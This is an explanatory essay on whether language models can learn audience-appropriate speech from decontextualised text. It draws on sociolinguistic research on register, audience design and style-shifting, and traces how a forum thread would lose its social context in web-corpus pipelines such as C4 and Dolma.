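# Can language models learn to suit their speech to an audience from text stripped of its social setting?

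## What it means for speech to be appropriate

"The patient expired at 4:10 this morning" is a grammatical English sentence that most adult speakers understand. A night nurse can say it to the colleague taking over the ward without anyone remarking on it. If she says it to the patient's daughter, the daughter will understand it but may resent the word "expired" for years. The sentence means the same thing in both conversations, but it suits the listener only in the first.

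An utterance is appropriate if it suits its speaker, audience, setting and purpose by the norms of the people concerned. It can be appropriate without being true. For example, "He slipped away peacefully" is an appropriate thing to tell a man's daughter after his death, whether or not it happened that way.

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn mostly from written text, which seldom records who wrote it, for whom, in what setting, or how readers reacted. A model can clearly learn from such text that "expired" sometimes means "died", but whether it can learn when to use the word is less obvious.

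### Register, dialect and style

The nurse's use of "expired" belongs to a register, a variety of language tied to a particular situation. Pescuma, Serova and colleagues (2023), in *Situating language register across the ages, languages, modalities, and cultural aspects*, treat register as variation within one person. For example, a student at a German university asks the enrolment clerk for a *Formular* (a form) but calls the same sheet of paper a *Wisch* (a scrap) when talking to a friend.

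A dialect is a variety of language tied to a group of speakers, while a register is tied to a situation. Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2025), in *The sociolinguistic foundations of language modeling*, stress that the two are independent, since people of any background can write a contract, and people of one background write contracts, jokes and shopping lists. The differences in one person's language across situations are register, and much of the difference between people in the same situation is dialect. Both can appear in one sentence, as in "The tenant shall not occupy the premises outwith the agreed hours", where "shall" and "premises" are typical of a lease and "outwith" is typical of Scottish English.

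Style is the least stable of these terms. Yang and Carpuat (2025), in *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer*, give one established linguistic sense, the language habits of a person (Shakespeare, say) or of a group in some period. They add that researchers who build language software also use the word for formality, which is closer to register, and even for positive or negative sentiment, which is arguably content. Sociolinguists who follow William Labov use it for how one speaker's language changes with the formality of the occasion. The term "style-shifting", for a speaker's movement between ways of speaking within a language, draws on this sense. So when researchers report that a model can imitate a style, it is worth checking whether they varied the author, the situation or the opinion.

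Social context is everything about the occasion that bears on these choices: who speaks, to whom, who else can hear, where, for what purpose, and how the listeners react. Pescuma and colleagues include the participants' age, status, education and social role. Listeners' reactions count as context because they are a large part of how people learn what suits an occasion.

### Hymes's four questions

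Dell Hymes (1927–2009), a linguistic anthropologist, argued that knowing a language takes more than knowing its grammar. He called the larger ability communicative competence, and *Dell Hymes and communicative competence*, a handbook entry on his work, presents the idea as an alternative to Noam Chomsky's linguistics, which studied grammar apart from its use. In Hymes's version of 1972, a competent speaker can answer four questions about an expression:

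- Is it possible? The grammar of English allows "the patient expired" and rules out "patient the expired".
- Is it feasible, meaning can a listener decode it without much trouble? "The patient the nurse the doctor trained washed expired" is grammatical, and hardly anyone can follow it at first hearing.
- Is it appropriate to the context?
- Is it done? Do people actually say it?

Whether speech is common and whether it is appropriate are separate questions. People constantly interrupt each other in meetings, even though they resent it. In a condolence letter, a sentence about the dead man's tomato plants may suit his widow exactly, even though nobody has written it before.

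Counting an expression in a corpus, a collection of texts, answers directly only the question of what is done. Imagine a corpus with 1,000 reports of a death, half to colleagues and half to relatives, with nothing to show which are which, and suppose that "expired" turns up in 500 of them. The staff might use the word every time among themselves and never with families. They might equally use it half the time with everybody. Either habit produces the count of 500. In symbols, if *u* is the expression and *c* the social context, the frequency in the corpus is

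P(u) = Σ_c P(u | c) · P(c),

and many different sets of values for P(u | c) add up to the same total. Appropriateness is a property of the pair, *u* in *c*, so the total cannot settle it unless the surrounding words give the context away. Even a known P(u | c) measures what people do in that context, which is some distance from what they approve of there.

Linguists debated this question about corpora well before anyone raised it about chatbots. In *The limitations of linguistics applied*, Widdowson (2000) objected to claims that corpus findings should decide what language teachers teach. Using Hymes's terms, he argued that corpus analysis covers what people have actually said, but not what the grammar makes possible or what the context makes appropriate. In his view, the texts in a corpus are traces of exchanges between people, and a computer can process only the traces. In *Texts, corpora,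 and problems of interpretation*, Stubbs (2001) replied that this misdescribes the field, because corpus linguists have little interest in what happens to occur once. They look for what is frequent and typical, since a reader can interpret an unusual instance only against that background.

Stubbs has a point. If most people behave acceptably most of the time, what is typical in a known setting is decent evidence of what is appropriate there. But the inference depends on knowing the setting, and an unlabeled corpus may not provide that information.

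The more direct method is to ask people. In one of the projects that Pescuma and colleagues review, participants rated how appropriate different forms of negation were in formal and informal contexts, in British and American English. They rated negative concord ("I didn't see nothing") as less appropriate in formal contexts than in informal ones, but the other forms showed no such difference. A pilot study in German measured reading times instead of asking for opinions, and found that readers spent longer on verbs whose register clashed with the formality of the context.

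Ratings can also mislead because listeners confuse register with dialect, although the two are independent by definition. Negative concord is regular grammar in many dialects, including African American Language (AAL), the variety of English used by many African Americans. A low score for it in a formal setting may therefore reflect raters' opinions of certain speakers as well as their view of the situation.

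### Norms and the reactions that sustain them

We need an account of where appropriateness comes from before we can say what would count as evidence about it. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024), written mostly at Google DeepMind, offers one with language models in mind.

Leibo and colleagues begin with how a person decides what to do. Following the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen, they suppose that people act as if they had answered three questions: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what does a person like me do in a situation like this? They propose that the brain finds the answer by completing a pattern, much as a language model continues a text. In their example, a hungry woman, Alice, likes apples and sees an apple and a banana on the table. The likely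 continuation is that she eats the apple. If she remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save it for him, she probably eats the banana. If she instead holds a general belief that eating apples is forbidden, she again probably takes the banana, but the belief may also affect what she does on other occasions that involve apples. In their notation, her action *a* is a sample from p(· | o, z), where *o* is what she observes, *z* is what she has in mind at that moment, including memories, and *p* is her learned sense of what comes next. They ask readers to judge the model by its usefulness and do not insist that people really work this way.

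One of the two kinds of pattern that matter for appropriateness is the convention, a behaviour that people reproduce because others have done it before. A thought experiment can test whether saying "hello" is a convention. If it is, then replacing every "hello" in a person's memories with "duck duck duck" would make her start greeting people that way. The more of her memories one edits, the more likely she becomes to say it.

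A norm needs something further, which they call sanctioning: any utterance or action that conveys social approval or disapproval. A behaviour is a norm when a conventional pattern of sanctioning, shared across much of a society, encourages it or discourages the alternative. The formal version again edits a memory. Let *m* be what a person remembers, and let *m′* be the same memory except that, next to some past instance of the act *a*, there is now a record that somebody disapproved. The person is sensitive to that sanction if

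p(a | z(o, m′)) < p(a | z(o, m)),

that is, if the remembered disapproval makes her less likely to do the same. She need not have been its target. Hearing about it in gossip is enough, and on Leibo and colleagues' account a rebuke counts as a sanction for everyone who hears it, whether or not the person it concerns ever does.

The theory explains why a man may joke about his own father's faults, while a friend who agrees too heartily has broken a norm, because the son and the friend have different answers to "what kind of person am I?" Norms are also arbitrary, in that a community could have settled on others, and they are not always good. Societies have treated slavery as appropriate, for example. Leibo and colleagues confine norms to dealings among strangers. Between friends and relatives, what is appropriate depends more on the history of the relationship, which an outsider cannot infer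 from the general culture.

Suppose that people made a certain kind of remark a hundred times and that listeners rebuked it ninety times. A learner with the whole record has good reason to avoid the remark. But if a learner has only text that leaves out the rebukes, the learner sees a hundred precedents, which by the definition of a convention make the remark more likely. Losing the rebukes can therefore reverse the evidence about the norm, not just weaken it. This is also true on the more common view, which Leibo and colleagues dispute, that people learn norms through reward and punishment, because the missing rebukes are the punishments.

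A language model could probably learn many norms from text alone, because writing is full of disapproval. People complain in print about rude waiters and tactless doctors, and Leibo and colleagues suggest that the most common sanction is to express a view about how someone in a given role ought to behave. A model would learn least about what they call implicit norms, which people apply consistently but cannot put into an agreed form of words, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation. It would also miss norms that work by keeping people silent. In a vignette they take from the philosopher Peter Railton, a senior colleague chats on the way to class with one who is coming up for promotion. Both have the promotion on their minds and neither mentions it, so a transcript would contain no trace of the norm. A reader also has to recognise a sanction as one. Jean Briggs, an anthropologist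 who lived with Inuit hosts in northern Canada, misunderstood repeated warnings about her displays of emotion, and her hosts had to escalate before she grasped that they disapproved. Removing the social setting therefore probably loses little information about norms that people argue about in print, but more about those they enforce with a look.

### How a model learns, and what to test

Developers train a language model in two main stages. The first and largest is pretraining, which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes in *The persona selection model* (2026) as learning to predict what follows the opening of a document, such as a book. The model processes an enormous quantity of text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, its internal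 numbers, to make the actual next token a little more probable. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given, such as a half-finished lease. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, using demonstrations of good answers, people's preferences between answers, rewards for success, or written norms. A model that has learned to follow requests in this way is called instruction-tuned. Post-training can also establish a manner of speaking. *An Introduction to Character Training*, a lecture from the RLHF Book, contrasts this with prompting a model to write as a burnt-out employee, which works surprisingly well but isn't stable.

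In Hymes's terms, pretraining trains a model on what is done, given the preceding words. Grieve and colleagues infer that a model represents whatever varieties of language its corpus represents, even if nobody knows which those are. Post-training adds people's reactions, but from an unusual group. Leibo and colleagues point out that a developer can tell its paid raters to apply a rubric, as jurors apply the law, and to set aside their own preferences.

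Suiting speech to an audience then takes at least three abilities. A model has to judge what is appropriate once somebody has described the situation, such as whether "expired" would suit the daughter. It has to recognise the audience when nobody has described it, such as from a message asking whether Dad is still in room 14. And it has to produce speech that suits that audience, which means coming up with "I'm so sorry, your father died early this morning" as well as rejecting "expired".

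People can have one of these without another. Railton also imagines Martha, the senior colleague from the earlier vignette, stranded overnight in Tokyo, where her old college friend Kisho lives. She recognises her audience but cannot judge what suits it, because she does not know what he would make of an unexpected call or whether inviting him to dinner would slight his hospitality. In ordinary talk, people often suit their speech to the setting without being able to state the rule they are following, as when they lower their voices indoors.

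Leibo and colleagues attribute chatbots' misjudged speech mostly to failures of recognition. They note that a chatbot knows only what its user tells it about themselves, and cannot even tell whether it is addressing one person or a crowd. Bland speech is therefore safest, which is why so many chatbots sound like a corporate helpline. They mainly propose adding more context to the prompt, without changing the model's weights. That would work only if the model can already judge and produce appropriate speech once it has the context. A test that names the listener in the question checks the model's judgment but not its recognition.

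## How people suit speech to an audience, and how children learn to

People recognise an audience and adjust their speech to it many times a day, mostly without noticing. Since the 1960s, sociolinguists have measured these adjustments by picking two forms that mean the same thing, such as "walking" and "walkin'", and counting how often a speaker uses each one with different audiences.

### Four kinds of hearer

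Bell (1984) argued in *Language style as audience design* that speakers vary their style mainly in response to their listeners. His audience design theory distinguishes four kinds of hearer by whether the speaker knows they are there, accepts them as part of the conversation, and is speaking to them.

| Hearer | Known to the speaker | Accepted as a participant | Spoken to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addressee | yes | yes | yes |
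| Auditor | yes | yes | no |
| Overhearer | yes | no | no |
| Eavesdropper | no | no | no |

When a doctor explains a scan to a patient, the patient is the addressee, and her husband in the next chair is an auditor. A man listening from behind the curtain is an overhearer if the doctor knows he is there. If she doesn't, he is an eavesdropper and cannot affect how she talks.

Bell claimed that a hearer's influence falls with each step down the table, and he tested this on other researchers' recordings. In Hawaii, Derek Bickerton had recorded a man he called Sailor, whose speech ranged between Hawaiian creole and standard English. Across three grammatical features, Sailor's speech was an average of 62 percentage points more standard when Bickerton interviewed him than when he spoke to a friend. When Bickerton joined a group of Sailor's friends, the shift was 29 points. A Swedish study of twelve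 features found an average shift of 28 points when a stranger was the addressee and 12 when a stranger was an auditor. Bell guessed that the influence might halve at every step, but he called this "pure supposition", and he had no such measurements for overhearers.

Auditors affect how people speak more when they might not understand. In Oberwart, an Austrian town where people spoke Hungarian and German, Susan Gal found that whenever someone who spoke only German joined a group, the others switched to German. Overhearers had a less predictable effect. Hungarian speakers at an inn in Oberwart changed to German when people at the next table asked them to, but Gaelic speakers in a Scottish bar refused a similar request to speak English.

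Published words can reach people the speaker did not have in mind. In a 1976 *Playboy* interview, Jimmy Carter, then running for president, used the words "screw" and "shack up" while talking about lust. On Bell's reading, the remarks suited the interviewer and the magazine's usual readers. But they offended religious supporters who would never have opened the magazine and mostly heard about the remarks second-hand.

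### The same newsreaders on two stations

Bell's own evidence came from radio news in Auckland in the 1970s. New Zealand's public broadcaster ran two stations from the same studios. YA was a national station whose audience had a higher social status, and ZB was a local community station. The same newsreaders worked for both, and some switched between them during the day. Bell counted how often they pronounced a "t" between vowels like a "d", so that "writer" sounded like "rider". New Zealanders associated this pronunciation with informality and with Americans. All four newsreaders in his published comparison used it more on ZB than on YA, by an average of about 20 percentage points.

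The newsreader, the studio and the kind of news were the same on both stations, so Bell concluded that the difference in audience explained the shift. He found a similar pattern across seven stations in more than 3,000 instances of another feature, dropping a consonant from a cluster (as in "wes' side"). Newsreaders dropped consonants less often on stations with higher-status audiences.

A critic could reply that the stations also differed as employers, since each had a house style and managers who were listening too. Bell reports in *The Guidebook to Sociolinguistics* that the linguist Nikolas Coupland found it unsatisfactory to establish the audience explanation by ruling out the others one at a time. The study therefore shows that newsreaders had two ways of speaking and knew which to use at each station, but it is weaker evidence that they were responding to the listeners themselves.

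Bell explains in *Leaving Home* that the YA newsreaders moved towards Received Pronunciation, the prestige accent of England, because their network modelled its language on the BBC. YA's listeners did not talk that way themselves, but they thought a competent newsreader should.

Bell calls orienting one's speech to an absent group "referee design". The speaker may admire the group from a distance. For example, British pop singers have often sung in American accents, usually with mistakes that their British fans do not notice. The group may also be the speaker's own. Jenny Cheshire recorded teenage boys in Reading, England, and found that most of them used more standard grammar with a teacher than with their friends. One boy who hated school made no such change on a key feature, and another, just back from months of truancy, was much less standard with the teacher than at other times. Bell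 attributes this to both boys siding with their absent friends.

Referee design makes the theory more realistic but harder to refute. A shift towards the listener's way of speaking counts as audience design, and researchers can usually explain a shift away from it by pointing to an absent group.

### Attention to speech

William Labov had given a different explanation in his work on New York City in the 1960s. He recorded people talking freely, answering questions, reading a passage aloud, reading lists of words, and then reading pairs of words that differ by a single sound. With each task they used fewer of the pronunciations that New Yorkers looked down on, such as "wit" for "with". People of lower social class used more of these pronunciations throughout, but every class used fewer with each task. Labov's explanation was that people paid more attention to their speech with each task. He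 asserted that styles lie on "a single dimension", the amount of attention a speaker pays to speech (quoted in Sharma 2018, *Style dominance*).

In the main experiment cited to support this, the psychologist George Mahl played white noise through headphones so that people could not hear their own voices. In some conditions they also faced away from the interviewer. Labov analysed how one speaker pronounced the "th" in words like "them". The speaker used the standard pronunciation 13 percentage points less often with the noise on, but only 4 points less often when facing away, which suggests that hearing oneself matters more than seeing the listener.

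Bell then looked at the same speaker's "th" in words like "thing", estimating the figures from the published results. Facing away lowered use of the standard pronunciation by 24 points without the noise and by 9 with it. The noise lowered it by 10 points when the speaker faced the interviewer, but raised it by 5 when the speaker faced away. Across both sounds, losing sight of the listener mattered at least as much as being unable to hear one's own voice. One person's consonants cannot settle the question, but much of the support for Labov's view had come from them.

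Paying attention to one's speech can also make it less standard. *Dialects and Style*, a textbook chapter, describes residents of Ocracoke, an island off North Carolina, who perform their dialect for tourists with phrases like "It's hoi toid on the sound soid" ("It's high tide on the sound side"). When they perform, they pay close attention to how they speak and sound much less standard than they do in casual conversation with relatives.

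The chapter also defends Labov, who never meant his account to cover speech outside the research interview. Within interviews, his later recordings in Philadelphia showed the same regular movement from casual to formal speech. Bell accepts that attention plays some part, since people may concentrate harder when they talk to a superior. But an explanation based on attention must also account for why the speaker paid more attention, and the reason is often the listener.

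### One teenager and two interviewers

John Rickford and Faye McNair-Knox (1994) tested Bell's theory on one speaker, an African American teenager in California whom they called Foxy Boston. In one interview she talked to McNair-Knox, a Black woman she knew, who had brought her daughter. In another she talked to a White woman she did not know. The researchers counted five features of African American Language (AAL).

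| Feature | Familiar Black interviewer | Unfamiliar White interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| No "is" or "are" ("She nice") | 70% | 40% |
| No -s on a verb after "he" or "she" ("He talk") | 73% | 36% |
| No possessive -s ("Janet book") | 67% | 50% |
| No plural -s ("three cat") | 1% | 0% |
| "Be" for what happens habitually ("He be talking all the time") | about 240 an hour | about 80 an hour |

The figures for "is" and "are" rest on 283 places where the words could have appeared in one interview and 176 in the other. *You Know My Steez*, a later study of speech style, notes that a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. The possessive figures come from only about ten places in each interview, so they mean very little. Foxy's use of the plural had almost no room to shift.

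Bell would predict these results, but so would Labov, because a teenager is likely to watch her words more closely with a stranger. The interviewers also differed in both race and familiarity, so the comparison cannot show which of these Foxy was responding to.

But in another interview with the same Black interviewers, Foxy was much less likely than usual to use "be" or to leave out "is" and "are". The conversation was less relaxed, she was attending a mostly White high school, and she had recently been to motivational programmes that promoted standard English as a way to get ahead. Rickford and McNair-Knox suggest that she had an absent group of standard speakers in mind, which is referee design. Labov's explanation is simpler here, that people monitor their speech in tense conversations. With the White interviewer, Foxy used many more AAL features once the talk turned to boys and dating.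 On Labov's account she was too interested in the subject to watch her speech, and on Bell's she was talking as she would to a friend. The Foxy interviews are good evidence that people adjust their speech, but both theories can explain them. The newsreaders are better evidence for Bell, because they had no obvious reason to concentrate harder on one station than on the other.

*Is Sociolinguistics Lacking in Style?* (1999) objects that nobody can explain one person's behaviour in an interview without paying equal attention to the other's. Rickford and McNair-Knox did count the interviewers' use of the features, and found that Foxy seemed to follow each interviewer's general level without matching it feature by feature.

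### Moving towards the listener, and away

The social psychologist Howard Giles proposed a theory of why people adjust their speech to the person they are talking to, which he called accommodation. In this theory, speakers converge, or speak more like the listener, when they want approval or want to be understood easily, as long as the effort seems worthwhile and no social norm forbids it. They diverge, or speak less like the listener, when they want to distance themselves. In one experiment, Welsh people broadened their accents when an English speaker with a prestige accent disparaged the Welsh language.

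Coupland's recordings of an assistant in a Cardiff travel agency show how finely people can suit their speech to a listener. The assistant was trying to sell holidays, so she had good reason to get on with her clients. They ranged from professionals, who never pronounced the "t" in words like "writer" as a "d", to unskilled workers, who did so 80% of the time. Her own rate was 26% with the professionals and 67% with the unskilled workers. Bell calculated that the assistant moved, on average, 55% of the way from her usual speech to that of clients of lower status than herself. Her shifts with clients of higher status were small and inconsistent.

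Giles and a colleague found that listeners can come to dislike a speaker who converges too far towards their way of speaking, because they feel patronised or flattered. A chatbot that simply copied its user's dialect could provoke the same reaction.

People also adjust to who they think the listener is. Leslie Beebe had Thai speakers talk to two people who spoke standard Thai, one ethnically Thai and the other ethnically Chinese. The speakers shifted towards Chinese-influenced vowels with the ethnically Chinese listener, even though that listener did not use them. So people sometimes adapt to a stereotype of their audience, and some of those adaptations are mistakes.

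### Speakers who change the situation

*Dialects and Style* describes a later approach, speaker design, whose supporters argue that people use style to create a situation as well as to react to one. The Cardiff assistant, for example, made her speech more like one client's partway through a conversation to show that she had stopped being offhand and was now going to help. The client had not changed, but the assistant's new way of speaking helped change their relationship.

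The chapter also describes a recorded conversation between two university friends, Alex, who was African American, and Lou, a Lumbee Indian from North Carolina. Alex used more AAL features and sounded less like Lou when they discussed race relations in Lou's home area than when they discussed race in general terms. Their ethnic identities stayed the same, but how much those identities divided them varied with the subject.

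Bell had allowed for this in 1984, calling it initiative style. He treated it as secondary then but later gave it equal weight. He still holds that it depends on ordinary usage. A speaker can sound intimate with a stranger only because listeners have heard that style among intimates. This seems right, but it does not explain how a form first acquires its associations. "Walkin'" may sound relaxed because people associate it with the working class, or people may use it to side with the working class because it sounds relaxed. According to *Dialects and Style*, probably no one can say which came first.

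Initiative style is hard to interpret without knowing what would have been normal. A woman who calls her husband "Mr Henderson" over breakfast is joking or furious, but only someone who knows they are married can tell that the name is odd.

### Switching between languages

Many people can choose between languages or language varieties, and code-switching is alternating between them within one conversation or text. The linguistic anthropologist John Gumperz distinguished two kinds, and he and Jan-Petter Blom observed both in Hemnesberget, a small town in northern Norway. In situational switching, speakers switch because the situation changes. When outsiders joined a group, the locals moved from their dialect to standard Norwegian. In metaphorical switching, the situation stays the same, and the speaker switches to draw on the other variety's associations. A man arguing with his friends in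 dialect might make his decisive point in standard Norwegian to sound authoritative.

Carol Myers-Scotton described the same behaviour in terms of expectations. In her theory, as summarised in *Beyond Bilingual* (Bush, Minnaar and colleagues, 2026), each kind of interaction has an unmarked choice, the language that the participants expect given their relationship and the setting. Any other language is a marked choice and signals that the speaker wants to change the relationship. In one of her examples, a woman comes into her brother's shop in western Kenya and talks to him in their home language. He greets her in it, then asks in Swahili what she needs, and keeps speaking Swahili while she continues in their home language. The home language is the unmarked choice between brother and sister, so by speaking Swahili he treats her as a customer, which makes it harder for her to ask for a favour.

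Bell thought that a bilingual's choice of language depends almost entirely on the listener and hardly at all on the topic. Bush and colleagues have evidence that topic matters too. They asked 42 university students in Curaçao and Aruba, where many people use Dutch, English, Spanish and the local creole, to hold two short conversations with a chatbot. English dominated both, but the share of messages in Spanish or the creole rose from 15% when the subject was university life to 24% when it was local food and culture. Bell could answer that local food brings to mind the people one eats it with, since he thinks topics affect style through the listeners associated with them. He admits this is one of the more tentative parts of his theory, and a difference of nine points is a weak test of it.

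### How children learn

Bell argued that a person's range of styles derives from differences among the people around them, and is normally narrower than those differences. In one exception, from a study of Tehran, social groups differed by at most 17 percentage points in their pronunciation of a certain vowel, while speakers shifted by 94 points between their casual and most careful speech. But if Bell is broadly right, a child needs varied company to learn a range of styles. On his account, children first learn to talk like their families and friends, and add other styles as they meet more people. When a language is dying, its last speakers use it only with people close to them and lose the styles they once used with strangers.

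Children adjust their speech to a listener by the age of four, though in the early 1970s many psychologists followed Jean Piaget in thinking that young children could hardly take a listener's point of view. Marilyn Shatz and Rochel Gelman (1973) asked four-year-olds to explain a toy to an adult and to a two-year-old. The children used shorter, simpler sentences with the two-year-olds, and more words for getting attention, such as "look". They spoke to other four-year-olds much as they spoke to adults. Even children with no younger siblings adjusted their speech for two-year-olds, so they cannot all have learned to do it by talking to a baby at home. They may have picked it up from adults, or they may have been reacting in the moment to a small listener who kept wandering off.

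Elaine Andersen's puppet studies, collected in *Speaking with Style* (1990), help separate these explanations, because a puppet does not react. She asked children aged about four to seven to voice puppets in a family, a doctor's surgery and a classroom. They gave fathers deep voices and blunt orders, and had mothers talk more gently. Doctors gave more direct instructions than nurses did. The youngest children relied mostly on pitch and tone of voice, while older ones also changed their vocabulary and grammar. The children produced registers for roles they had only heard other people play. Some of what they had learned was a stereotype, and may not have matched how their own fathers spoke.

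Bilingual children adjust even earlier. Fred Genesee and colleagues recorded two-year-olds in Montreal who heard mainly French from one parent and mainly English from the other. The children used more French with the French-speaking parent and more English with the other. The researchers then introduced strangers who spoke only one of the languages, and most of the children used more of that language with the stranger than with their parents. They could not have been following a habit learned with a particular person, since the strangers were new to them.

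Parents adjust their own speech too, so children hear style-shifting from the start. *A model of rational interlocutors* (Wu and Cai, 2026) cites evidence that speakers use fuller references, where a pronoun might otherwise do, with younger children than with older ones. Jennifer Smith, Mercedes Durham and Liane Fortune (2007) recorded parents and small children in Buckie, a town in north-east Scotland where people say both "house" and "hoose". The parents used "hoose" more in play and daily routines, and "house" more when teaching or disciplining. The children, who were about three, showed the same pattern, so they had evidently learned both pronunciations and when people use each.

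Children use these skills differently. In Purcell's study of children in Hawaii, a boy called Danny quickly shifted his speech to match whoever he was talking to, while a girl called Beth briefly switched to another variety to be funny or friendly. In a New England village in the 1950s, John Fischer found that a "model" boy, who did well at school, used more "-ing" and less "-in'" than a "typical" one. The learning continues after school. In *Girlz II women*, Rickford and Price (2013) revisited two African American women whom researchers had recorded as teenagers, and concluded that their speech had changed with their stage of life.

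Parents teach some of this explicitly. Esther Greif and Jean Berko Gleason (1980) had an assistant give young children a present while a parent watched. Few of the children said "thank you" unprompted, but parents often told them to, and most then did. Parents teach grammar less explicitly. Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon (1970) found that parents' approval depended mainly on whether a child's sentence was true. One mother answered "That's right" when her daughter said of her "He a girl", which was true but ungrammatical.

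An ordinary childhood therefore supplies several kinds of evidence about what suits an audience. They usually arrive together, so these studies cannot say how much each one contributes:

- **A visible addressee.** The child can usually see who is being spoken to, and roughly how old they are and what they are doing. The child can also see who else is in the room.
- **Contrast across addressees.** The child hears the same mother talk to a baby, a neighbour and a doctor, sometimes about the same thing on the same afternoon. The speaker stays constant, so the listener is the likeliest reason for the difference.
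- **Reactions.** Listeners laugh, frown, look puzzled or hand over the wrong toy. A child also sees how people react to what others say.
- **Correction.** Adults tell children to say "please", to lower their voices, and not to call the neighbour fat, at least while she is listening.

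## What a training corpus keeps of the social setting, and what it loses

A child who hears her father apologise to a neighbour can see both of them, and she often knows what he did. A language model may get the same apology as a line of text. How much of the scene comes with it depends on what the writer recorded and how developers processed the text before training.

### One forum thread, step by step

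Suppose a newly qualified nurse, username nightshift_ana, posts on a nursing forum one evening in March 2019. She gets three replies and then writes again.

| Message | Characters | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Ana asks how to tell a woman by phone that her husband has died | 700 | 40 |
| An older nurse tells her to say "died", never "expired", and then to stop talking | 800 | 25 |
| Someone jokes that the patient "checked out early" | 40 | −6 |
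| Another nurse tells the joker that this is no way to talk to someone who has to make that call | 110 | 31 |
| Ana thanks the older nurse and describes the call | 150 | 12 |

On the forum's own page, a reader can see who wrote each message, when, in answer to whom, and how people voted.

**Crawling.** Most open training corpora draw mainly on Common Crawl, a public archive of more than 250 billion web pages. Its crawler copies the whole page, so almost nothing is lost at this stage. But the archive dates each page by when it was copied, and many pages don't show when they were written. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) therefore had to estimate the age of pages in C4, an early and influential web corpus, from the day the Internet Archive first indexed them. About a third of the pages had no such record.

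**Text extraction.** Software then pulls the main text out of the page's code. The pipeline in *CuraWeb* (2026) discards headers, footers and advertisements at this point. Indentation that shows who is answering whom is part of the page's layout, so it tends to disappear as well, although the messages usually stay in order. Gan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CORTEX*, compared four well-known corpora and found that none of their pipelines extracts metadata such as the publication date. Developers do generally keep the web address, which they use for filtering, but in ordinary pretraining the model never sees it. (Some researchers have tried putting it back as a label.)

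**Filtering.** A classifier estimates how likely a page is to be in English, and both CuraWeb and an older corpus, Dolma, use a cut-off of 0.5. Rules then clean up the text. C4's rules delete any line that has fewer than three words or doesn't end in a full stop or similar mark. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024), in *Dolma*, kept a version of the punctuation rule because it improved their models' scores. Their version would delete "Hi all", "Thanks so much x", and any line containing only "nightshift_ana" or the time of posting. C4's version would also delete "Dear Mrs Okafor," because a comma doesn't end a sentence.

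Dolma's pipeline also deletes individual sentences that a classifier scores as hateful or sexual. If the joke had been obscene, the pipeline might have deleted it but kept the rebuke, leaving no sign of what prompted the rebuke.

Developers deduplicate training text because models learn more efficiently without repetition. In CuraWeb this step cut 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. Dolma's pipeline also removes repeated paragraphs, and Soldaini and colleagues give the example of the byline under all of one author's articles. An author who publishes more therefore has her name removed from more of her articles.

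Deduplication also makes polite formulas rarer. If ten thousand people post "Sorry for your loss." as its own paragraph, removing exact duplicates leaves roughly one copy. The phrase will still be common inside longer paragraphs, but its frequency in the corpus no longer measures how often people say it.

**Shuffling and packing.** Finally, developers usually shuffle the documents and join them end to end to fill sequences of a fixed length. In *Olmo 3* (2025), a recent open model, that length is 8,192 tokens for most of training. Ana's thread might share a sequence with a patent and a soup recipe, far from anything else she wrote. Developers also split long documents, so a couple's quarrel in chapter 20 of a novel can reach the model without chapter 3, in which they married. Olmo 3's developers add a later stage with longer documents, but it uses at most 100 billion tokens, compared with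 5.9 trillion in the main stage.

These steps have stayed fairly stable, though their order varies. *K2-V2* (2025) describes processing its web text by extraction, language identification, filtering by web address, line cleaning, quality filtering, removal of personal information and deduplication.

### The same thread on Reddit

Ana's thread would have lost more if she had posted it on Reddit and it had gone into Dolma's separate Reddit collection. Soldaini and colleagues had 378 million Reddit posts and comments with the reply structure intact. They trained models of 1.2 billion parameters on three versions of this data: every message as its own document, comments from a thread joined into a dialogue, and whole threads including the opening post. The models trained on separate messages did best, so Dolma's Reddit collection stores each message as its own document.

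The tests mostly covered question answering and common-sense reasoning, which don't depend on who is talking to whom. Soldaini and colleagues suspect that the artificial formatting of the joined threads worsened the results, but they leave the question open.

They also removed comments with fewer than 500 characters or fewer than three votes, opening posts with fewer than 400 characters, and anything its author had deleted or a moderator had taken down. Ana's question and the older nurse's advice would survive as two unconnected documents. The joke would be removed because it is too short and has too few votes. The rebuke and the thanks have plenty of votes but would be removed because they are too short.

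Removing the joke arguably helps, since it set a bad precedent, but the rebuke was the evidence that the joke was bad. The votes were also evidence of what readers approved of, but the pipeline uses them only as a cut-off, so a comment with three votes looks the same as one with three thousand. The cut-off probably removes conversation disproportionately, because comments deep in a thread, where people are answering one another, tend to get fewer votes.

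Reddit supplies only about 3% of Dolma's tokens. Other forums come in as ordinary web pages, and their threads may stay in one piece.

### What survives in the words

Even after all this, Ana's question still says that she is a nurse, that she has to make a phone call, and that the listener will be the dead man's wife. The reply still says which word to avoid with whom. It is therefore wrong to think of a corpus as a heap of usage with no context at all. The hospital corpus in which "expired" turns up 500 times, with no sign of who heard it, is an extreme case. Real text contains a good deal of its own setting:

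- Letters and emails often open with a greeting, and "Dear Sir" and "hey you" say a lot about who is reading, where the line rules have spared them.
- People who reply often quote or restate what they are answering, so one side of a conversation can contain part of the other.
- Novels and memoirs describe the people who are speaking. "'You'll want to sit down,' the doctor said, in the voice he kept for relatives" supplies the speaker, the listener and the tone.
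- Etiquette columns and guides for new managers state norms outright, usually with the audience attached.
- A good complaint about rudeness includes what the waiter said, to whom, and why it was out of order.

Authors also describe themselves. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) identified 10.3 million websites in Common Crawl with a page about their creator. Among sites run by individuals, 78% of these pages mentioned a social role, such as teacher or pastor. The researchers could pair each description with another page from the same site. A model trained on shuffled documents usually gets the two pages separately, so it may see a pastor's description of himself and his sermon with nothing to connect them.

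Some of these kinds of text are much more common than others. Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Register Always Matters*, used a classifier to sort a large English web corpus by register. They counted about 545 billion tokens of narrative, mostly news and blogs, and 314 billion of forum discussion, but only 32 billion of interviews and speeches. Dolma's books come from Project Gutenberg, which collects public-domain works, so many of the manners in them are several generations old.

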